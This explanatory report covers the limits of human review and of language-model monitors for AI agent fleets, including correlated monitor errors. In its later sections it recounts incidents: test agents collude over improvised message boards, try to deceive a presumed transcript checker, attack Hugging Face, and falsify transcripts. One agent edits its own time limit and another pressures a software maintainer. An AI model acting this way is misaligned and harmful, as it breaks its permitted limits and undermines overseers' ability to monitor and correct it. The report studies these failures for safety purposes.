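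Mitchell and colleagues also fear a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce them, and the next version will be harder to review. This remains a hypothesis, but if it is correct, every copy of the new model in a large fleet would have the same persuasive habits.

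### What supervisors need to see

*The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's report for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. A team of biologists and computer scientists there tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary laboratory tasks: running an analysis, making a plot, updating a results file. The team examines the outputs and logs afterwards, without watching the agents work, and asks whether a scientist would accept the method.

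In some cases an agent appeared to have finished the task, but closer inspection showed it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The result alone would not have revealed this, because an unsound method can produce the same number as a sound one. A reviewer who sees only finished work can therefore approve a result that scientists should not rely on.

Passi and Singh conclude that to intervene in time, supervisors need to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, and be able to control it. They argue that many products provide the means to intervene and little else, but a pause button doesn't help a person who can't tell when to press it. They also expect reliable agents to be harder to supervise than unreliable ones, since people become complacent when things nearly always go well. Passi also co-wrote the position paper with Mitchell and Ghosh, so the two works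 are not independent support for the same view. The laboratory is also an unusual workplace, because its staff look for agents' failures as part of their research.

### How much one person can read

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), published by the company, reports that by August 2026 the agents its employees direct interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. If the six-to-one ratio held for those employees too, a person who did nothing but read could keep up with about 12 agents. Non-technical staff probably use agents less than engineers do, which would make the limit lower. A supervisor with 250 such agents could read at most a twentieth of their output.

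The company's employees have responded with what the report calls "meta-work". Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that this work rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. It includes managing other agents, which is how some accounts describe it, but Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, also lists writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output.

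One company, which makes the agents and uses them heavily, now devotes a larger share of its AI sessions to organising and checking AI work. This share is a count of sessions, so it doesn't measure how many hours people spend supervising or how well they do it. An employee who builds a tool that summarises agents' logs adds to meta-work today but may save many hours of reading later, so the increase could mean that supervision is becoming a heavier burden or that staff are getting better at it.

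Another figure from the report needs similar care. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, writes that 80% of session delays come from agents waiting for people, while Business Today makes the different claim that agents spend 80% of their session time waiting. Neely also notes that an agent left idle overnight counts as waiting for a person who has gone home, so the figure may be a poor measure of how overloaded people are during the day.

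### Fewer prompts, better interfaces and hard limits

None of this proves that human review has to fail. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes many ways to improve it. Reviewers could record their own judgment before seeing the agent's. An agent could finish a coherent piece of work and present all its changes together, instead of interrupting at every step. Organisations could rotate reviewers, give them breaks and have them regularly do the underlying task without AI. They could also choose reviewers who don't gain from a quick approval.

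After the first three tasks in the Python study, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, but such feedback is easy to provide, and most reviewers never learn what they missed. Participants also readily noticed faults that caused a check to fail. Better automatic tests can therefore help more than reminders to be careful, because they make silent defects visible.

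Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust, since few people study them closely and the explanations can be wrong. There is also early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI, so a company that sells agents may find it hard to add friction that its customers don't want.

Reducing the number of approval prompts is more popular. According to The Decoder, Anthropic argues that manually approving every action creates friction without necessarily improving safety. The company has a commercial interest in reducing friction, but the evidence on fatigue supports its argument. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring each agent according to the harm it could do, so that an agent that summarises meetings gets far less attention than one that checks loan applications. This is risky because someone has to decide in advance which agents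 and actions are harmless.

An organisation can require human approval for every irreversible action, instead of relying on the agent's confidence. Suppose that 20 of the fleet's 1,000 hourly actions are irreversible, such as deleting a database or sending a payment, and that 2% of them are errors, the same rate as for other actions. If agents flag 70% of errors and reviewers catch 90% of those, an irreversible error gets through about once every seven hours. If a person has to approve all 20 actions and still catches 90% of errors, one gets through about once every 25 hours. One or two people can manage 20 careful reviews an hour. Banning these actions would prevent the errors entirely, but the fleet could no longer do that part of the work.

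The agent must not be able to change such a limit. Passi and Singh recount that when the company Sakana AI tested its automated researcher in 2024, some experiments exceeded their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend it.

Srikumar and Nguyen object that hard limits work only for failures that somebody has predicted. Few organisations would have listed changing a name in a chat directory as a dangerous action, for example, because it is easy to reverse. Yet when one agent renamed itself Alex Turner, nobody changed the name back. Organisations also cannot count on undoing mistakes by restoring an agent to an earlier state. Wang and colleagues judged that this would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In the rest, the fault usually lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would follow again.

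Someone or something still has to review everything the agents do outside the list. People can read so little of it that many organisations have another language model review it first. That model doesn't get tired, but it may miss the same errors the agents do.

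## Language models checking language models: how alike their errors are

A monitor that reads every agent's records will still miss some failures, so an organisation might add a second monitor to check what the first one passed. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If their misses correlate at 0.6, the formula for joint failures gives

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1−p) = 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%

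Out of 1,000 failures, the first monitor misses 100. An independent second monitor would catch 90 of those, but the correlated one catches only 36.

| Correlation between misses | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that both monitors miss | 1% | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 8.2% | 10% |
| Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches | 90% | 72% | 54% | 36% | 18% | 0% |

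The same arithmetic applies to an agent and its monitor. If each would get 10% of tasks wrong when attempting the same set, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the monitor would fail 64% of the tasks the agent fails. The danger is greatest when both would make the same mistake, because if their mistakes differ, the monitor may still notice that it disagrees with the agent.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

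Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted these shared mistakes in two public collections of multiple-choice answers. One comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and covers 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford University's HELM, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% of the time on HELM. Picking at random among the wrong options would have produced a match 12.7% and 33% of the time. These chance rates differ because most Hugging Face questions have ten options and the HELM questions have four.

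Two models from the same company matched about seven percentage points more often on Hugging Face and two points more often on HELM. On Hugging Face, a shared architecture added about eight points. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM. According to the published regression, two average models from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the HELM questions they both got wrong, compared with about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate. An organisation would normally choose accurate models as monitors, and the errors of accurate models were the most alike.

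*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure for legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

A count of matching wrong answers ignores how confident each model was. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure, CAPA, that takes this into account and also corrects for the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, A. If every question has k options and the models on average give probabilities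 a₁ and a₂ to the right one, then

chance agreement C = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

CAPA = (A − C)/(1 − C)

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree. Suppose two models are fully confident in every answer, choose among four options and agree on 80% of questions. If each is right half the time, chance agreement is 33% and CAPA is 0.70. If each is right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 65% and CAPA is only 0.42, because accurate models often agree just by both being right.

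Even after this correction, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar errors. Other studies of the same generation of models also report high correlations. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. The models' results correlated at 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families, and the study estimated that all 17 together were worth fewer than three independent voters.

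In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This overstates how far the models share mistakes, because a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, even if they reason independently. But Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, so surprising events probably don't explain the whole figure.

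### When a model grades another model

Suppose a monitor has no answer key and checks an agent by comparing the agent's answers with its own. Out of 100 tasks, the monitor gets 20 wrong and the agent gets 30 wrong. Both are wrong on 15 of the tasks, and on 9 of those they give the same wrong answer.

The monitor then passes nine of the agent's 30 errors. It also rejects five right answers, on the tasks that only the monitor would get wrong. It therefore counts 74 of the agent's answers as right, when 70 are.

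If a better agent gets only ten tasks wrong and the other assumptions stay the same, the monitor passes three of the ten errors and rejects 15 right answers. It therefore accepts 78 answers as right, when 90 are. About two-thirds of the answers it rejects are right. A monitor weaker than the agent can thus send people mostly false alarms and still pass errors that it shares with the agent.

When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family, and underrated more accurate ones.

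Goel and colleagues tested nine judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families. They had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions in their own words, and each judge decided whether the answers were right without seeing a solution. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity, as measured by CAPA. For example, the largest Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model right on 71% of questions and a large Llama model right on 67%. When the same two models answered the questions as multiple choice, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the large Llama model 51%.

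The 0.84 correlation is partly automatic, because a judge that relies on its own knowledge passes answers it agrees with, and CAPA also measures agreement. Accurate models, which one would expect to score well, also tend to be more similar to a capable judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The bias was generally weaker in larger judges.

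These judges graded answers to exam questions. A monitor that reads an agent's record can also check whether a file exists or a test ran, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on how it would have done the task itself.

### Many copies of the same model

If one monitor is unreliable, an organisation can run the same model ten times and take the majority view. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with ten agents that bet on questions with one right and one wrong answer. The agents traded in random order for three rounds, and each bet only if its confidence in an answer exceeded the market price. Agents that had been right before had more money to bet with.

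In most of the experiments, all the agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. A market of ten agents reached 67.6% accuracy, give or take 5.2 points, while one agent working alone reached 70.2%. The experiment shows no sign of a benefit from using ten agents, but it doesn't show that the market did worse, because the single agent's result falls within the uncertainty range. Markets with 5 to 40 agents stayed between 66% and 70%.

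The researchers also compared four models of similar size: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GLM-4 9B. When the same model answered twice, its errors correlated at 0.679 on average. By the formula for the effective number, ten agents running the same model are therefore worth about 1.4 independent ones. The errors of two different models correlated at 0.396.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation between copies to preference optimisation, a stage of training that makes a model more likely to give the kind of answers that people or a scoring model rated higher. They compared versions of Tulu 3, an openly documented family of models, from before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy also rose, by about ten points in the larger model, so an organisation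 would be reluctant to skip this training just to make its monitors less alike.

The choice of questions may have inflated these correlations. The questions come from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, which models can easily pick up from the same training text. Each question also had only one wrong answer, so any two agents that erred made the same error.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) helps explain why copies add so little. It tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and separated each model's average error on a question from the random variation between its attempts. The random variation was almost uncorrelated (-0.01 to 0.03), so repeated attempts cancel it out. The average errors remain however many times a model repeats the question, and they correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 between different models on the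 measures least affected by extreme values. Removing the 5.5% of questions whose answer-key entries the study flagged as possibly wrong changed little.

A second run of the same monitor can therefore catch a failure that the first run missed by chance, but it is much less likely to catch one that the model usually misses.

### Results with models from 2026

Most of these models are old by late 2026. The best evidence on newer ones comes from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026). The paper tested 15 models from nine companies, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later widened the comparison to 67, including GPT-5.5. Among the first 15, errors correlated at 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one.

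If two monitors each miss 10% of failures, and their misses correlate as strongly as the errors of Chen's models, both miss the same 4% to 5% of failures, and the second catches about half of what the first missed. But Chen's models were answering exam questions, not monitoring agents. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) measured actual monitors and found correlations of about 0.18 among weak ones and 0.58 among competent ones from different model families.

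Chen's work replicates the main finding of Kim and colleagues on newer models, but not every detail. Models from the same family were only slightly more alike than models from different families, with correlations of 0.53 versus 0.46 on the easier tests and 0.40 versus 0.38 on the harder one. He didn't test whether judges favour models that resemble them, or whether ten copies of a 2026 model are worth more than 1.4 independent models, so those two results still rest on small or older models. His paper is also a single-author preprint from a company.

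### Hard cases or shared blind spots

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Random rankings would have left out only 0.3% (0.75²⁰), but they are a poor baseline for judging whether the models agree too much, because 20 careful human recruiters might also all reject applicants who fit the job poorly.

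Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise this objection to the whole line of research, including *Correlated Errors*, which Garg co-wrote. If every model gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, their errors correlate even if the models have nothing in common. To allow for this, they borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates an ability θ for each model and an easiness d for each question:

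P(right answer) = Φ(aθ + d)

Here a is how much ability matters for that question, and Φ turns any number into a probability. They subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result and correlated the differences. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option counted as a hard item.

On the HELM data, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. But a second experiment showed that this method can hide a real correlation. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked independent. Correlations between them appeared as the researchers added models from other companies. If the data include only similar models, a question they all get wrong looks hard, and their shared weakness can be detected only when a different kind of model gets it right.

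An organisation that tests monitors from only one supplier may likewise conclude that the failures they all missed were too hard for anyone to catch.

How much adding monitors helps depends on whether they miss the same failures because those failures are hard or because the monitors share a blind spot. The table shows two fleets in which each monitor misses 10% of failures and any two monitors' misses correlate at 0.6. In the first, about 16% of failures are hard, and each monitor independently misses 64% of these and catches all the others. In the second, no monitor can detect 6.25% of the failures, and each independently misses 4% of the rest.

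| Monitors | All miss, if some failures are hard | All miss, if there is a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 6.25% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 6.25% |

The fleets look identical with two monitors, but with ten, the first has almost no undetected failures and the second has hardly improved. Chen proves more generally that, for three or more models, the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all of them fail together.

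He therefore counted joint failures directly. All 15 models were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in the easier mixture, or 3.3%. When he gave 330 mathematics problems to all 67 models, they all failed on 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The large pool behaves more like the fleet with a blind spot than the pairwise figures suggest. The counts are small, though, and a mistake in an answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

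Jo and colleagues prove that any pattern of joint errors can be described as question difficulty, if each model can have a different chance of getting each question wrong. Under that description, a shared blind spot is a set of questions that every model has a 100% chance of getting wrong. Whether shared errors are called difficulty or blind spots matters little to a supervisor, who needs to know how many failures none of the monitors catches.

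Several findings don't depend on the baseline. The two-monitor calculation holds whatever causes the correlation, provided the monitors face the same mix of failures in use as in the test. Chen's counts of joint failures also stand. In the prediction-market study, questions that were hard for all models could explain the correlation of 0.396 between different models, but not the higher correlation of 0.679 between copies of the same model on the same questions. Jo and colleagues still found two clusters of models in the Hugging Face data. The clusters matched the models' developers more closely than the subjects the models were good at, so the researchers conclude that some shared behaviour is real.

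They don't show whether the HELM models' errors are independent or whether the models are all too similar for the method to tell. The claim that errors become more alike as models improve is also less certain than it first appeared. The questions that two very good models both miss are more likely to have a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, and the baselines that Kim, Goel and their colleagues used don't account for that.

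### How well models supervise agents at work

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether a monitor will stop an agent in time, which exam questions can't show. The agents worked in a simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, cancelled orders, sent emails and corrected stock records. They typically failed because they overlooked something, such as a memo that changed the promised delivery dates or an order number hidden in an image.

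Five current models each supervised the same 87 recorded runs. Of these, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success, but the models weren't told which. Before every irreversible action, the supervisor received the run so far and could allow the action or replace it, but it could replace only one action per run.

To measure the effect of an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to that moment and let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own original action. They included the second set because agents sometimes recover without help. The damage prevented is the difference between the two success rates, in percentage points. The net score averages the effect over all 87 runs and deducts five points for each intervention.

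| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it intervened | Rise in success, failing runs | False alarms | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

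The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run and in about one in seven of the successful ones, so they were good at telling the two apart. They were worse at choosing an action that rescued the run. The best supervisor raised the success rate by less than half. This is partly because the rules allow only one intervention, and an agent can repeat a mistake later.

About two-thirds of the failing runs came from agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was also one of the two best supervisors. Even if every run by the other agents had succeeded under its supervision, it must still have raised the success rate of its own copies by about 15 points to reach its overall result. A model can therefore catch another copy's mistakes, at least when that copy overlooked a document. The supervisor examined each action afresh and reasoned for thousands of words about whether to allow it. A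 mistaken belief that both copies share would probably be harder to catch.

Models that could explain a failure were not always as good at preventing it. In a separate test, models saw the whole failed run, knew that it had failed and could choose any step to correct. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 45.2 points in that test, but by only 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. The other three supervisors that took both tests showed no clear difference between them. Five of the 62 failed runs could not be repaired by any of the thirteen models that took the test on finished runs, though correcting a single action may not have been enough to save those five.

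In a working fleet, failures would be much rarer than the 71% in this test, so false alarms would matter more. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 runs are heading for failure and the supervisors perform as they did here. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna would each rescue about seven runs, but Haiku would raise about 39 false alarms and Luna more than 300. If each intervention costs as much as *ReplayRCA* assumes, Haiku's supervision would still be worthwhile, but Luna's would not. The false-alarm rates are very uncertain because the test included only 25 successful runs, and the false alarms in the test did no measurable harm. But if a person had to review each one, 300 extra cases per 1,000 runs would recreate the overload that monitors were meant to relieve.

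### Imperfect monitors and colluding monitors

The agents in the back office made honest mistakes, and the supervisors had no reason to hide them. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, argues that the same is roughly true of current models in general. He thinks people can arguably no longer supervise AI reliably and at scale, but that alignment, meaning how well models follow what people intend, has continued to improve. He connects this improvement to the absence of "very significant scheming or collusion". That absence allows people to use models to monitor other models, and he calls it perhaps the most important good news in AI safety so far.

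Whether one model can usefully monitor another depends on how models go wrong. A model may follow its instructions badly, for example by claiming more confidence than it has or by exploiting a loophole in a task. Another model can still be a useful monitor in this case, because it is also trying, imperfectly, to follow its instructions. But if models secretly pursue goals of their own, a monitor might ignore its instructions and protect the agent it is supposed to watch. The correlation between the agent's serious failures and the monitor's misses would then be close to 1, and more monitors of the same kind would add almost nothing.

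Barak says that alignment isn't improving fast enough to keep up with the growing stakes, and that researchers need to develop ways to monitor and align systems with vast numbers of agents instead of studying one conversation at a time. He also warns that developers must keep watching for scheming. Current models already understand much about their situation, so if they began to scheme, even measuring how well aligned they were would be hard.

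His critics think this last concession undermines the good news. Tests can find some kinds of misalignment, but no known test can show that a model has none. A model that hides its goals well would produce the same reassuring results as a model with no hidden goals. Developers also correct the bad behaviour they find, so the behaviour they can observe will improve whether or not the underlying goals do. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a reply published the next day, adds that developers could succeed in making today's products behave well without making it safe to build a system far more capable than people.

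Barak accepts that tests miss things and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. He argues that this leaves a limited gap between how aligned models appear and how aligned they are. Critics mostly disagree with him about the size of that gap. They doubt that anyone can put a limit on it, and they expect covert behaviour to become more likely as models become more capable, so they consider its absence so far weak evidence about later models.

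The evidence on correlated errors can't settle this. *ReplayRCA* supports Barak's view that imperfect models can catch one another's honest mistakes, but neither it nor the exam-question studies tested models with something to hide. A long record without collusion is also limited evidence if models would collude only under conditions they haven't yet faced, just as records from ordinary days can't show what a fleet will do in a power cut.

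An organisation can depend less on the monitors' honesty by having people audit a random sample of the cases the monitors passed, but the audit can miss rare failures and failures that reviewers don't recognise.

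## Agents that influenced one another: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tests, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on the AI hosting company Hugging Face. None seems to have started its test with that plan. Agents can therefore collude on a large scale without the lasting secret goals that Barak's critics worry about.

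Most of the details come from two documents dated 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and an independent investigation by two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analyses more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote out before they acted.

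### From a missing file to an attack

The tests came from ExploitGym, in which an agent must use one particular weakness to break into a program. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some are probably impossible. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software from a shared package store. Some agents that were stuck searched the store for a way to cheat and noticed traces of other agents there. They began to leave notes for those agents, and the notes grew into a message board.

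Other OpenAI agents had already done the same thing in the spring, during training.

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training posted a request for a missing file | Nothing |
| 26 May | Agents got unauthorised internet access | An internal team saw activity on the board and some of the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the package store | An alert led staff to the tests, but they advised that stopping them wasn't necessary |
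| 4–7 July | The agents' heavy traffic put the store out of service | Security staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the store and allowed the tests to resume |
| 8 July | New agents set up a new message board | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to the tests, and a day later to the link with Hugging Face |

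Three hours after the new board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The board's founder gave its notes to another agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget, and this second agent began assigning work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments from it, directly or through other agents.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, and could have got full marks by submitting them. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a checker would read their transcripts and reject such answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such checker. The agents spent days trying to learn about the supposed checker or deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly as part of this effort, to look for records that would show how the scoring worked.

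On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online. Early the next morning, it extracted internal data from one of the company's servers. After another agent repeated this and posted the result, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. By that afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually downloaded four private code repositories.

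At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. All 11 main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but they don't know what it was. The attack had therefore lost most of its strength before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, and a week before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

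### What the agents' reasoning shows

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To get credentials or infrastructure for shared use | 66 |
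| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program under test | 25 |
| To help peers or the group | 21 |

The researchers didn't have time to check these labels closely. The labels suggest that most agents joined because the attack seemed useful, and only a minority joined out of loyalty or because another agent told them to. But this probably understates the influence of other agents, because an agent that joined to learn about the scorer had usually heard from others that the attack was possible.

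Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One acknowledged this, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused to take part at all, after it judged the activity malicious.

Some agents gave up their own chance of success for the group. Agents on the board wanted to know what happened after an agent submitted its work, but none could observe this because submitting ended its run. They therefore recruited agents with little time left, asking them to carry out risky experiments and leave the results behind. One recruit with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run early, but agreed after others urged it to. Wanting to pass its own test doesn't explain this decision well, although the agent also thought its chances of passing were already close to zero.

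Agents sometimes restrained one another too. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent obeyed. The veto stopped only that email, and hundreds of agents continued to attack the company.

### Why so many agents acted alike

The agents shared a model, a task, a style of training and a message board, and each of these could explain part of their behaviour.

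The evidence for the shared obstacle is strongest. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of ExploitGym, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this set. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board, presumably because they had more time to get stuck and search. But if OpenAI assigned the tasks evenly, several thousand agents had unsolved ones and only about 1,200 agents used the board, so having an unsolved task wasn't enough to bring an agent there.

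Some similarities appeared without contact. The agent that founded the main board didn't know that others had started a smaller one five hours earlier. When the board became crowded, two agents apparently invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. One would expect this from copies of the same model with the same problem. Nobody used the first mailbox. Other agents later copied the second, and at least one of them wrote in its reasoning that it was adopting the new convention, so contact must explain that part of the spread.

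Agents running on at least two OpenAI models joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol accounted for about a tenth of the transcripts from agents that used the board. If these rounded figures are right, agents on the research model were roughly twice as likely to join the attack as agents on Sol. The choice of model probably mattered, though differences in the agents' budgets or starting times could also explain the gap.

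OpenAI thinks its training contributed. It trains models to split up work, with one agent launching a few others and exchanging information with them through an official tool. When OpenAI later reviewed the training records, it found that some agents had learned to improvise their own channels when the tool was switched off, and that training had rewarded this. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were supposed to keep separate, rose sharply. Training also rewarded agents for probing their surroundings when the intended way to do a task was blocked.

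This is a plausible cause, but the records can't show how agents without such training would have behaved. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson notes that agents running on another company's model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, also coordinated without permission in British tests that July. He thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training. If it doesn't, this training can't be the whole explanation, and models may learn to coordinate simply because it helps them succeed.

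Contact between the agents best explains when they joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, most of them soon after one agent's success became known. Without the board, each would have had to find the credentials and the way in by itself. The agents learned from the same post that others were attacking and that the attack worked, so the sudden rise in participation doesn't show that they simply imitated one another.

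It is unclear how much more the agents could do together than separately. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Anderson cites an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. He suspects that coordination helps more in real attacks, where one agent can build on a weakness that another has found.

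The obstacle explains which agents looked for help, and contact between agents explains why so many turned to Hugging Face on the same morning. Neither explains why almost none refused. The most likely reasons are the model and its training, but separating their effects would take an experiment. Researchers could train two versions of a model, one without practice in working under another agent, and show both the same message board. Neither report describes such a test.

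### Permissive tests and a selected group of agents

OpenAI had deliberately removed several safeguards to measure everything the models could do. It had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work, and the models refused less than its commercial ones. Anderson writes that OpenAI had also disabled its monitoring systems for these tests. OpenAI reports that its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding work rather than research tests. Some ordinary security monitoring was still running and produced the alerts in the timeline.

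In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its commercial products could reduce agents' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, but the finding is still a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary customer's agents.

The agents on the board were also a selected group. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 90% who joined the attack are therefore weak evidence of how a well-behaved agent would respond to the same messages. These agents might have accepted their peers' example because it justified something they were already inclined to do.

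The investigation had limits too. OpenAI set the investigation's dates, excluded its own response and could redact non-public information. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that the NTSB has after accidents.

Because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They found no sign that it lied, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. The agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, though all the cases the researchers found were small and obvious tests.

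### Ten runs out of 122

The British tests took place from 25 to 28 July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations, during 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges. None of the actions succeeded, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the actions occurred in ten of the runs, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

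In one case, according to Anderson, Mythos 5 pressured a volunteer who maintains open-source software to accept malicious code. Agents in separate runs also coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created.

An agent took unsanctioned action in 8% of AISI's runs, while 58% of the OpenAI agents on the message board joined the attack. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 58% leaves out all the agents that never found the board. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents in total, 3.5% of them attacked Hugging Face, and if it ran 50,000, 1.4% did, both well below AISI's rate.

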